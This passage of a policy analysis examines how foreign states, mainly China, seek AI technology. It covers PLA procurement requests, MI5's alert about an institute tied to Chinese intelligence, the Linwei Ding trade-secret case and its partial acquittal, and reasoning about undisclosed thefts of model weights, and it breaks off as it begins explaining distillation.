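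American policy already applies a similar test to foreign investments. Under the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), officials reviewing them should consider whether the technology is available abroad, whether it could have military uses and whether the deal would help American innovation. The strategy's stated aim is to "protect without inhibiting" research. It calls for recruiting top foreign talent and rolling back excessive classification, and also for denying fundamental research funding to companies that the US government lists as Chinese military companies.

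To see how the test works, suppose researchers find a way of filtering training data that cuts the computing power needed for a given result by 30%. A university group might publish it, or a frontier developer might find it first, keep it secret, and use it with many other methods to train a model.

| | Published method | Unpublished training method | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a rival | A 30% saving, for anyone able to apply it | The same saving, until the rival finds the method itself | A finished model, without the cost of training it |
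| Difficulty of rediscovery | None, since the rival can read it | Uncertain, perhaps weeks or years | High, since the rival must train a comparable model |
| Cost of guarding | High and pointless after publication | Restricted meetings, documents and teams | Secured servers, and software for using the weights without copying them |
| Result | Leave open | Guard if rediscovery would be slow | Guard until comparable weights are public |

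The unpublished method is the hard case. Suppose a rival spends $1 billion a year on training and would need nine months to find the method itself. Suppose also that tight security has a 50% chance of preventing a theft that would otherwise succeed. The expected saving that security denies the rival is then:

0.5 × $1 billion a year × 30% × 0.75 years = $112.5 million

If the rival would find the method in two months, the figure falls to $25 million. Precautions that cost $60 million would therefore be worthwhile in the first case and wasteful in the second, though the method is the same. This calculation assumes that a dollar denied to a rival is worth the same as a dollar spent at home, but a government that fears a war might value the denied dollar more. If the rival cannot buy enough chips at any price, a method that saves computing power is also worth more to it than the money.

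The developer usually has to make this decision without knowing how close its rivals are, and it may not learn that they already had the method until they publish it. This is a good reason to give secrets an expiry date, as the executives in 1982 wanted, and to review them when similar work appears in public.

The weights file is an easier case because all three answers favor guarding it. The file carries the benefit of the filtering technique, every other method and all the computing power used in training, and most employees do not need a copy to do their work. The main uncertainty is how long the file stays valuable. Once anyone can download a comparable model, a thief gains little from stealing the file, and guarding it mainly protects the developer's business.

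Advanced chips also do well on the test. Officials can stop physical goods more easily than ideas, and making chips depends on the kind of recipe that worried Corson's panel. The panel's example of a gray area was integrated-circuit research that merged into production technology. The main drawbacks of guarding chips are lost sales and a stronger incentive for rivals to make their own.

### Weak points in the narrow approach

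Open hiring makes methods harder to guard because know-how spreads through people who work together. For this reason, the National Academies panel was willing to keep some foreign citizens off sensitive government projects. A laboratory that hires anyone can't guard its training methods if it shares them with all its staff.

Supporters of the narrow approach can answer that access should depend on the project, not on citizenship. Someone might join the laboratory freely but learn the details of the filtering technique only if their work required it. Such a rule would also guard against American employees who might sell secrets, whom a nationality rule would miss. It brings back compartmentalization on a smaller scale, and it works only if a few projects hold most of the value.

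The test can also miss rivals that are not yet strong. In 1982, the National Academies panel noted that US policy was to help China improve its industrial technology, and that China was generally thought to have only a limited ability to put such technology to military use. A condition based on near-term military advantage would have let through much that helped China over the following decades. Supporters of restrictions can fairly say that AI may change faster than any list. But the same history is a reason not to choose research partners by nationality, because governments change their minds about who their rivals are.

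The other risk is that the list of guarded assets grows, as the 700-page list did. The August 2026 strategy lists 15 critical technology areas, and the AI and autonomy area has 12 subfields. The White House says this list doesn't include everything relevant to national security, and its main use is to direct research spending. But if officials used it to decide what to guard, they would guard far more than weights, unreleased methods and chips.

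### Where the three views part

People who favour openness, narrow protection or broad restrictions can all accept that foreign states try to obtain AI technology. They disagree about the factual questions that follow, and their disagreements match Corson's steps fairly closely.

1. **What do states want?** A state that wants a working model for its army or police will look for weights, which suits narrow protection. One that wants to build its own AI industry needs methods and experienced people as well, which strengthens the case for vetting and other limits on access. If it mostly wants science that it can already read, new restrictions will achieve little.

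2. **What have they taken, and how?** Supporters of restrictions suspect that the worst thefts remain secret. Corson's panel saw secret evidence and still found that open research had contributed little, but that evidence concerned Soviet spies and American universities more than forty years ago. The route matters as much as the amount. Thefts from company servers call for better security at companies, while losses through joint research would support limits on collaboration.

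3. **How much did it help?** A stolen file has no military effect until someone uses it. The openness view is strongest if rivals would soon have made the same progress alone. The case for restrictions is strongest if a theft could save a rival years, especially during a period when AI is doing much of the research itself. Narrow protection makes most sense if a few assets account for most of the gain.

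4. **What do controls cost?** Aschenbrenner's case for strict security used a 10% slowdown as its example. Universities would add the students who never come, the partnerships that never form and the errors that outsiders would have caught. These losses are hard to count because they consist of things that did not happen. The National Academies panel asked the government to keep a regular tally of the restrictions it placed on research through contracts and similar agreements, which would give anyone trying to measure the cost a place to start.

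## Do foreign states want AI for more than hacking?

If foreign states want AI for missiles, cameras and drones as well as for breaking into computer networks, governments may need to guard more than the models and methods that help with hacking, because much more research might be worth stealing. China's armed forces have openly asked suppliers for AI for nearly all of these uses. It is much harder to find public evidence that a state has stolen AI technology for a particular purpose other than hacking.

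When a state announces that it wants a technology, that is weaker evidence that it has obtained the technology than a theft or purchase would be. But announcements are often the best evidence of what the state wants the technology for, because a buyer has to tell suppliers what to build.

### Weapons and command systems

A foreign military's requests to suppliers are the best public record of what it wants from AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

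Many of the requests were for decision support systems, which gather information and help a commander decide what to do. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, or assess damage using drone pictures. Hacking tools were one of many things the PLA requested.

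Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. CSET found no requests for a major weapons system. A request also doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything useful. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

Later requests name particular models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to translate text, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

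Some of this interest has led to purchases. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build the tools. In a story carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

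Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips. Others warn that one of its smaller models sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, and that tests have used too few samples to be convincing.

These contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants AI for command and weapons. They aren't evidence that it stole any, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the PLA doesn't need spies to get its models. They do show that a foreign method can end up in military use once a Chinese company has it, whatever the company wanted it for.

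According to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, some Chinese universities and research institutes without well-documented defence links also win PLA contracts for AI products with clear military uses. A foreign university could check a partner's known military ties, find none, and still be working with a military supplier.

Courts have confirmed that states steal other technology with military value. In the 2022 address, MI5 cited Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer whom a US court had convicted of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from the American aviation sector. The case shows that the MSS steals for purposes other than hacking, but it does not concern AI.

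### Surveillance and propaganda

The PLA's requests for surveillance technology are unusually specific. One called for storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Others called for cameras that could identify people from the side with up to 97% accuracy, or track at least 350 vehicles at once. Many of these systems would guard military bases. The PLA also sought digital tools, such as one for recovering data from uninstalled phone apps and checking payment records for gambling. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets of these tools were soldiers, civilians or someone else.

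The army also wanted to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One request described a library of material in at least ten languages that operators could use to replace faces in videos and generate false scenes. Another was for portable deepfake systems to use in Tibet.

Chinese police are trying similar technology, using DeepSeek's models with video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. But the Jamestown Foundation describes most of these projects as pilots and says police mainly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

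All of this evidence concerns stated wishes and domestic purchases, not theft. China is already a leader in facial recognition, so its police and army have less reason to steal surveillance technology than, for example, advanced chip designs.

### Covert communication and the MI5 alert

MI5's espionage alert of 30 September 2026 is the clearest public allegation that an intelligence service sought foreign AI research for a stated purpose. It was the first such alert MI5 had published on its own, and it concerned the China General Technology Research Institute, also known in English as the China Academy of General Technology. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) describes the institute as part of a state-owned conglomerate.

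MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS, and that its main purpose was to fund academic research "that directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 academics linked to Britain had contributed to its projects. Their subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object.

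MI5 said that many of the academics and institutions would have acted in good faith, because the institute's links to the MSS were obscure. Some may not have known that the institute was involved. *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes MI5's explanation that an academic might contribute to a Chinese research project without realising that the institute was paying for it. Times Higher Education went further than MI5, reporting that all of the more than 100 academics had contributed unknowingly.

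According to China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), the *Guardian* reported that some academics had received honours as well as research money, and that MI5 believed it had clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. Neither detail was in MI5's main statement, and the evidence is not public.

Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reports that the Sheffield Tribune, a local news outlet, identified three papers that the institute had funded. Such papers can show that the institute paid for research involving British academics, but not that the MSS controlled the institute or used the results.

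The alert also changed the academics' legal position. MI5 pointed them to two offences in the National Security Act 2023, obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service (section 17) and conduct likely to give such a service material assistance (section 3). As Stan explains, a person commits the section 3 offence only if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that their conduct is likely to have this effect.

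Before the alert, an academic could plausibly say that nobody outside the intelligence world knew who was behind the institute. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that publishing the alert makes this defence much weaker. Anyone who continues research supported by the institute now ought to know who is behind it.

MI5 told universities to review all current and planned work with the institute immediately, and to check whether it was the ultimate funder of their other Chinese collaborations. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, went further and wrote to university heads asking them to help staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Checking the ultimate funder may be harder, because Britain has no national database of international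 research collaborations and a university often can't see where a foreign partner's money comes from.

China's embassy in London denied all the allegations and lodged a formal protest. According to AsiaOne, it urged British intelligence to stop "spreading falsehoods" and undermining academic exchange between the two countries.

If MI5 is right, the activity described in its alert was covert funding rather than theft in the usual sense. A funder can benefit even if researchers publish everything, because it can choose which problems they work on and get to know the people who can solve them.

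The alert partly supports the claim that states want AI for more than hacking. The MSS appears to have wanted more than hacking tools, since hiding a message in a photograph is different from breaking into a network. But according to MI5, the research still served espionage. The alert is not evidence that the institute was collecting AI for tanks, hospitals or car factories.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) concluded from public sources that a second Chinese institute, the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application, was almost certainly affiliated with the MSS. The institute researches steganography that could support covert communication, and it and its subsidiary also develop, import and sell technology. These findings make it more plausible that the MSS would pay for such research, but they do not independently confirm MI5's account of the other institute.

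### Chips and supercomputing

PLA units have asked for American chips by name. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export rules restrict, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In July 2025 another request called for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations. A year earlier, a unit had sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. (A core hour is one processor core running for one hour.)

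McFaul and Bresnick say these are a few of hundreds of such requests between 2023 and 2026. The requests show that some PLA units were willing to try American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. But many other notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter export controls, acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

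A request for a restricted chip shows that someone wants to buy it, and a supplier might have to smuggle it to them. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET wrote in September 2026 that large-scale smuggling was undermining American controls on AI chips. Smuggling differs from stealing a design because the manufacturer usually still gets paid for the chip and keeps its secrets. Linwei Ding stole chip designs from Google, but the judge threw out his convictions for doing so to benefit China's government.

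Chip purchases also reveal little about their purpose unless the buyer explains it. The laboratory that wanted H100s named its research topic, but the unit that wanted the H20 server described only a "demonstration and verification system", which could mean a simulated weapon or many other things.

### Vehicles and robots

China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is also testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles. Other procurement notices call for drones from DJI and robotic dogs from Unitree, both Chinese companies, so the PLA is buying at least some of this technology at home.

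The best-known China-linked prosecutions in the US over self-driving technology involve former Apple engineers. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's car project. He had told Apple he was leaving to work for Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. In 2023 the US Justice Department announced charges against Weibao Wang, who had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. Wang had flown to China in 2018, the night after agents searched his home.

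Prosecutors charged both men with theft of trade secrets, not economic espionage. The cases show a foreign commercial link, and they show that thieves value AI for uses other than hacking. They do not show that a state wanted the technology. Software that helps a car recognise obstacles might also help a military vehicle, but that is not evidence of a military buyer.

### Biology and medicine

The evidence is weakest for biology and medicine. City AM, reporting on the 2023 warning by MI5's head, listed the life sciences with AI and quantum computing as fields in which Chinese theft of research could cause problems, but the list doesn't describe an actual theft.

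The PLA has asked for a language model system to search online data for early signs of infectious disease. It has also requested an algorithm to monitor pathogens and give early warning of them. An army has ordinary reasons to want both, and the PLA did not mention foreign research or biological weapons in either request.

CSET's definition of an AI-related procurement document excluded medical systems, so a search based on it would miss most of the PLA's requests for medical AI. Finding few such requests would therefore not show that the PLA has little interest in medical AI.

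### States other than China

Nearly all the evidence above concerns China, but other governments use AI in war. Probasco and colleagues mention the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as systems that support military decisions. These examples make it likely that any capable military would value better AI, but they do not show that other states steal it.

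MI5's head spoke in 2022 of covert threats from Russia and Iran as well as China, but all his examples of foreign services or companies acquiring technology and expertise involved China. This may be mostly because the speech was about China. The procurement evidence has a similar bias. The PLA published thousands of requests that researchers could read, while a state that keeps its requests secret will look less interested than it is.

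### What a theft reveals about its purpose

A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights of a frontier model could use the model to find weaknesses in networks, translate intercepted messages, plan military supplies or help engineers design a missile. It would be hard to tell from the theft which of these uses the service had in mind.

A simple calculation shows why. Evidence should change the odds between two explanations according to how much more likely it is under one than under the other:

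Odds after the theft = odds before × (chance of this theft if the aim was hacking ÷ chance of this theft if the aim was weapons design)

An analyst might initially think a foreign intelligence service is three times as likely to want AI for hacking as for weapons design. If the service steals a model's weights, which it would be equally likely to do for either purpose, the odds remain three to one. If it instead steals software for recognising submarines from sonar data, which is perhaps 20 times as likely if its aim is weapons, the odds become 20 to three in favour of weapons. These numbers are invented, but thefts of specialised technology are much stronger evidence of purpose than thefts of general-purpose models or chips.

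Even specialised requests can be ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" used in some PLA notices can also mean any object that a computer is meant to detect. Underwater tracking software can follow fish as well as submarines. Probasco and colleagues reasonably assumed that the maritime requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them.

The most direct evidence of a state's purpose would be tasking documents, which tell intelligence officers what to collect and for whom, but these are normally secret. The nearest public equivalent is what an officer asks a recruit to provide. MI5 described a British aviation expert who went through what appeared to be a company's recruitment process and travelled to China twice. The company, which was run by Chinese intelligence officers, asked and paid him there for detailed technical information about military aircraft. That request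 showed a military interest far more clearly than the theft of a general-purpose model would.

Contracts that name the end user are the next best evidence, because they show who will use a technology and sometimes what for. Procurement notices describe the intended use in the buyer's own words, but buyers publish them before anyone has supplied anything. Neither normally shows where the supplier got its methods. The public record therefore documents thefts and intended uses but does not link the two. To link them, investigators would have to trace a stolen file or method from its developer to a particular contract or weapon.

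A foreign state's motive for stealing a general-purpose model may not matter much to the developer or its government. An intelligence service that steals weights for hacking can quickly pass them to the army, so the case for guarding the weights does not depend on proving the motive. The motive matters more for proposals to restrict whole fields of research. Limiting access to work on robotics or medical AI because spies are after it requires evidence about that field, which the theft of a chatbot does not provide.

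## What court cases and intelligence warnings have shown

Many claims about stolen AI technology have never been tested in court. Those against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, are among the most fully tested. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen trade secrets and had done so to benefit China's government. The judge later let only the theft convictions stand.

A claim can pass one kind of check and fail a stricter one, so it helps to know who has checked it.

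| Kind of evidence | Who has checked it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdict | A jury, and then the trial judge | Ding's theft convictions | Covers only what prosecutors chose to charge |
| Criminal charge | Usually a grand jury, which hears mainly from prosecutors | Engineers accused of taking Google technology to Iran | The defence has not yet answered |
| Intelligence warning | Officials who have seen secret evidence | MI5's alert about a Chinese research institute | Outsiders cannot check the evidence |
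| Security company's count | The company's own analysts | Yearly totals of detected intrusions | The company sells protection |
| Unnamed source | The writer who quotes the source | The security expert Aschenbrenner cites | Readers cannot judge what the source knows |

A charge can go untested for many years. In 2026 the US Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Prosecutors had alleged that the companies stole DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Dropping the case does not show that they were innocent, but anyone who treated the charge as a proven theft during those 15 years did so without a verdict against the companies.

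The accusation about Iran needs the same caution. Even if the engineers took Google's technology there, that alone would not show that they meant to help Iran's government. Prosecutors faced the same problem with Ding.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres, so he had authorised access to much of what he later took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

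The documents covered Google's equipment for training and running AI models. They described the company's own AI chips, the machines built around them, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights.

Reports of how much he took vary widely, partly because some count everything he copied and others count only what prosecutors tried to prove was secret and valuable. Prosecutors first spoke of more than 500 files and later of more than 1,000. By the time of the trial the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked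 the jury to treat only 105 of those documents, about one in twelve, as trade secrets.

### The Chinese ventures

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. While in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, Ding joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

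By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, similar to the work he did at Google. He did not tell Google about either company.

Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate a 7% stake in return for investment. In November 2023 Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. That month he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

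Prosecutors' evidence of a link to the Chinese state came mostly from the last months of 2023. An investor presentation cited government policies that encouraged a domestic AI industry. An internal memo dated 14 December described plans to sell Zhisuan's services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese state sponsors such programmes to attract researchers abroad, and offers them salaries, research funds or laboratory space to bring their knowledge to China. In his application, Ding promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence also showed he intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom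 chips.

### How Google found out

Google first noticed a later upload, which Ding made on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's information. He did not mention the files he had uploaded in 2022 and 2023. Later that month he downloaded those files to his personal computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

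On about 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

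Google already had many of the protections that security specialists recommend. It required two-factor login, logged file transfers, used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, and limited network access for staff who travelled to China. The logs were very useful once investigators knew whom to look at, but a sales pitch Ding had made to investors led them to the main theft. Someone quietly passing the same files to an intelligence officer would not have given Google that clue.

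Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagree about how many other people could have taken the files. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. If the lawyers' number is even roughly right, Google could have greatly reduced its exposure by limiting access to particular documents, without restricting hiring.

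### The verdict

The trial lasted 11 days, and the jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. He was charged with one count of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft for each of seven categories of documents.

Prosecutors argued that the engineer copied Google's documents as his business needed them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, they said he uploaded more of them when potential investors in China wanted more technical detail. They also said the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

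Ding's lawyers replied that the material was not secret enough to count as trade secrets, and that he had made notes to remember his own work. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. They did not need to, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the copy is never passed on. The jury found that Ding took the documents, but not that a Chinese company or agency received them, so citing the case as a loss of American technology to China goes beyond the verdict.

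After the verdict, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The charges did not require prosecutors to prove that he acted on anyone's behalf, and the judge later found that they had not proved even the weaker claim that the charges did require.

### Why the judge rejected the espionage counts

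Prosecutors charged Ding only with theft in March 2024 and added the espionage counts in February 2025. His lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss those counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute does not require a government's sponsorship or coordination, according to Courthouse News.

To convict Ding on the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he stole the secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit China's government or a body it controlled. They could do this without showing that he had a spy handler, was paid or acted on orders from Beijing.

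In June 2026 Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left for a later ruling whether Ding also meant to benefit China's government.

The difficulty was that the thefts prosecutors had described to the jury took place between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence about state bodies came from September to December 2023. At a hearing before the judge ruled, prosecutors suggested two ways to connect the thefts to the later evidence.

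One possible inference was that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to say a reasonable jury could find that beyond a reasonable doubt. He found it very hard to conclude from Ding's actions in September or October what Ding had intended in April.

Prosecutors also argued that the download to Ding's own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. By then he was applying to the talent programme, so the evidence of his intent would have dated from around the time of the download. Chhabria doubted that a theft he regarded as complete in April could still be going on in December. He also said prosecutors had not argued to the jury that the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

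The ruling of 20 August suggests that the espionage counts might have failed even if the timing had been better. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Even the evidence from late 2023 "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

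The espionage statute covers any kind of benefit to a government, including the benefit of buying a good AI supercomputer from a seller who cares only about the money. But the crime depends on what the thief intended or knew, and Ding had copied the files months before the judge saw signs of a plan to sell to the state.

His clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, see the ruling as an example of how a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. But clumsiness is fairly weak evidence about who wanted the technology, since an intelligence service might also recruit someone careless.

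The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the acquittal to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China. This makes the legal test sound stricter than it is, because someone can commit economic espionage without working for a government. The acquittal shows that the evidence at this trial was too weak for a rational jury to convict, not that Chinese officials had no interest in Google's technology.

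The conviction of Xu Yanjun for conspiring and attempting to steal aviation secrets was much stronger evidence of espionage by the Chinese state than Ding's case, because Xu was an MSS officer. Ding's case now shows only a theft for a private Chinese start-up, though that is still a reason for Google to protect its documents.

### A short sentence, then sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for Google's losses. He also fined Ding, but reports differ on the amount, probably because one of them added or dropped a zero. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)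 gives $25,000.

Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause any.

Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in southern California, received a much longer sentence: 46 months, after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the secrets he stole included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. The two cases differ too much to infer from their sentences how judges view AI theft in general.

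Ding's sentence also doesn't show how useful the documents would have been to a competitor. Google kept its own copies, so its loss could be small even if a rival stood to save years of work. Restitution is based on the victim's loss, but a government deciding whether to restrict access to AI also has to consider the rival's gain, and Ding's trial produced little evidence of one.

The US government continued to act against his business after the acquittal. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities on 19 October 2026. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. Beijing strongly opposed the move, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts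 US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

These sanctions are consistent with the judge's ruling, because the State Department could act over a theft without proving to a jury that Ding had meant to help China's government. But they do not supply that proof, and a reader who saw only the sanctions might easily think a court had found the theft to be a state operation. Ding was appealing his theft convictions at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

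### Warnings, counts and the choice of cases

Intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted messages and human sources that they would never reveal at a trial, so they may be right about something that no prosecutor could prove. But outsiders have no good way to tell when an agency is wrong. Officials were also confident about Ding, and in his case a judge could examine the evidence and reject part of their account. MI5's alert about the China General Technology Research Institute has had no comparable public test.

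Public cases are also a poor guide to which countries steal the most. In February 2023 the US Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop illegal exports of sensitive technology to hostile states. Investigators who concentrate on certain countries will find more cases involving them, whatever other countries are doing. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He was still willing to let the charges go ahead, and Ding's theft was real. But a list made up mostly of China-linked prosecutions partly reflects where the US government has looked.

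Security companies such as CrowdStrike publish counts of the intrusions they detect, including attacks that never reach a court. These companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures. They choose what to count and which increases to put in a headline, though that is no reason to think they invent intrusions.

Even an accurate count of intrusions can be misleading. Suppose a security company protects 1,000 customers and finds 50 intrusions one year, then protects 1,500 customers and finds 75 the next. It can truthfully report a 50% increase, although the rate is still one intrusion for every 20 customers. Better detection software could produce a similar rise with no change in the number of attacks. Attributing an intrusion to a state also requires a judgment that outsiders can rarely check. And someone who breaks into an AI company may want customer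 records or email rather than AI technology.

### Model weights, and what silence proves

Supporters of restrictions most fear the theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. The documents Ding stole, for which he was convicted the following month, described chips, machines and software rather than model weights.

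How reassuring is this? Suppose that three thefts of weights have in fact occurred, and that each had a 20% chance of being both detected and disclosed. Each theft then had an 80% chance of staying hidden. If the three are independent, the chance that the public has heard of none of them is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

Under these assumptions, even if three thefts had occurred, the chance that none had come to light would be slightly above 50%. That chance would fall below 5% only after 14 thefts. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can estimate with much confidence. If each theft had an 80% chance of coming to light, the chance of hearing about none of the three would be under 1%.

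The lack of public cases is still weak evidence against theft. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that there have been three thefts or none. The chance of hearing nothing is 100% if there were none and 51% if there were three, so after hearing nothing this person should lower the chance of three thefts from 50% to about 34%. Hearing nothing is always at least as likely when there have been no thefts as when there have been some, so people who treat it as a sign of how well spies hide their work have the reasoning backwards.

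The independence assumption may also be wrong. If one intelligence service used the same hidden access for all three thefts, investigators would probably discover all of them or none. If that were certain, the chance of discovering none would be 80%, the same as the chance of missing a single theft.

Ding's case also suggests how long a theft can take to become public. He began uploading files in May 2022, and the charges became public nearly 22 months later, in March 2024. He was careless enough to advertise his Google experience to investors. If a more careful thief copied a model's weights in 2025, the public might well have heard nothing by December 2026.

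## Training a rival model on another company's outputs

Linwei Ding copied confidential Google documents, but a company can also learn from a rival by using the answers that the rival's model sells to customers. In 2026 American AI developers, and then the US government, accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of these answers and training their own models on them. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It is a routine part of AI development, so the argument is mostly about how the companies got the answers and how much they gained.

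### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer works in three steps:

1. It sends the teacher a large set of prompts.
2. It collects the answers and keeps the useful ones.
3. It trains the student on the prompts and answers, adjusting the student's weights until the teacher's answers become likely responses.

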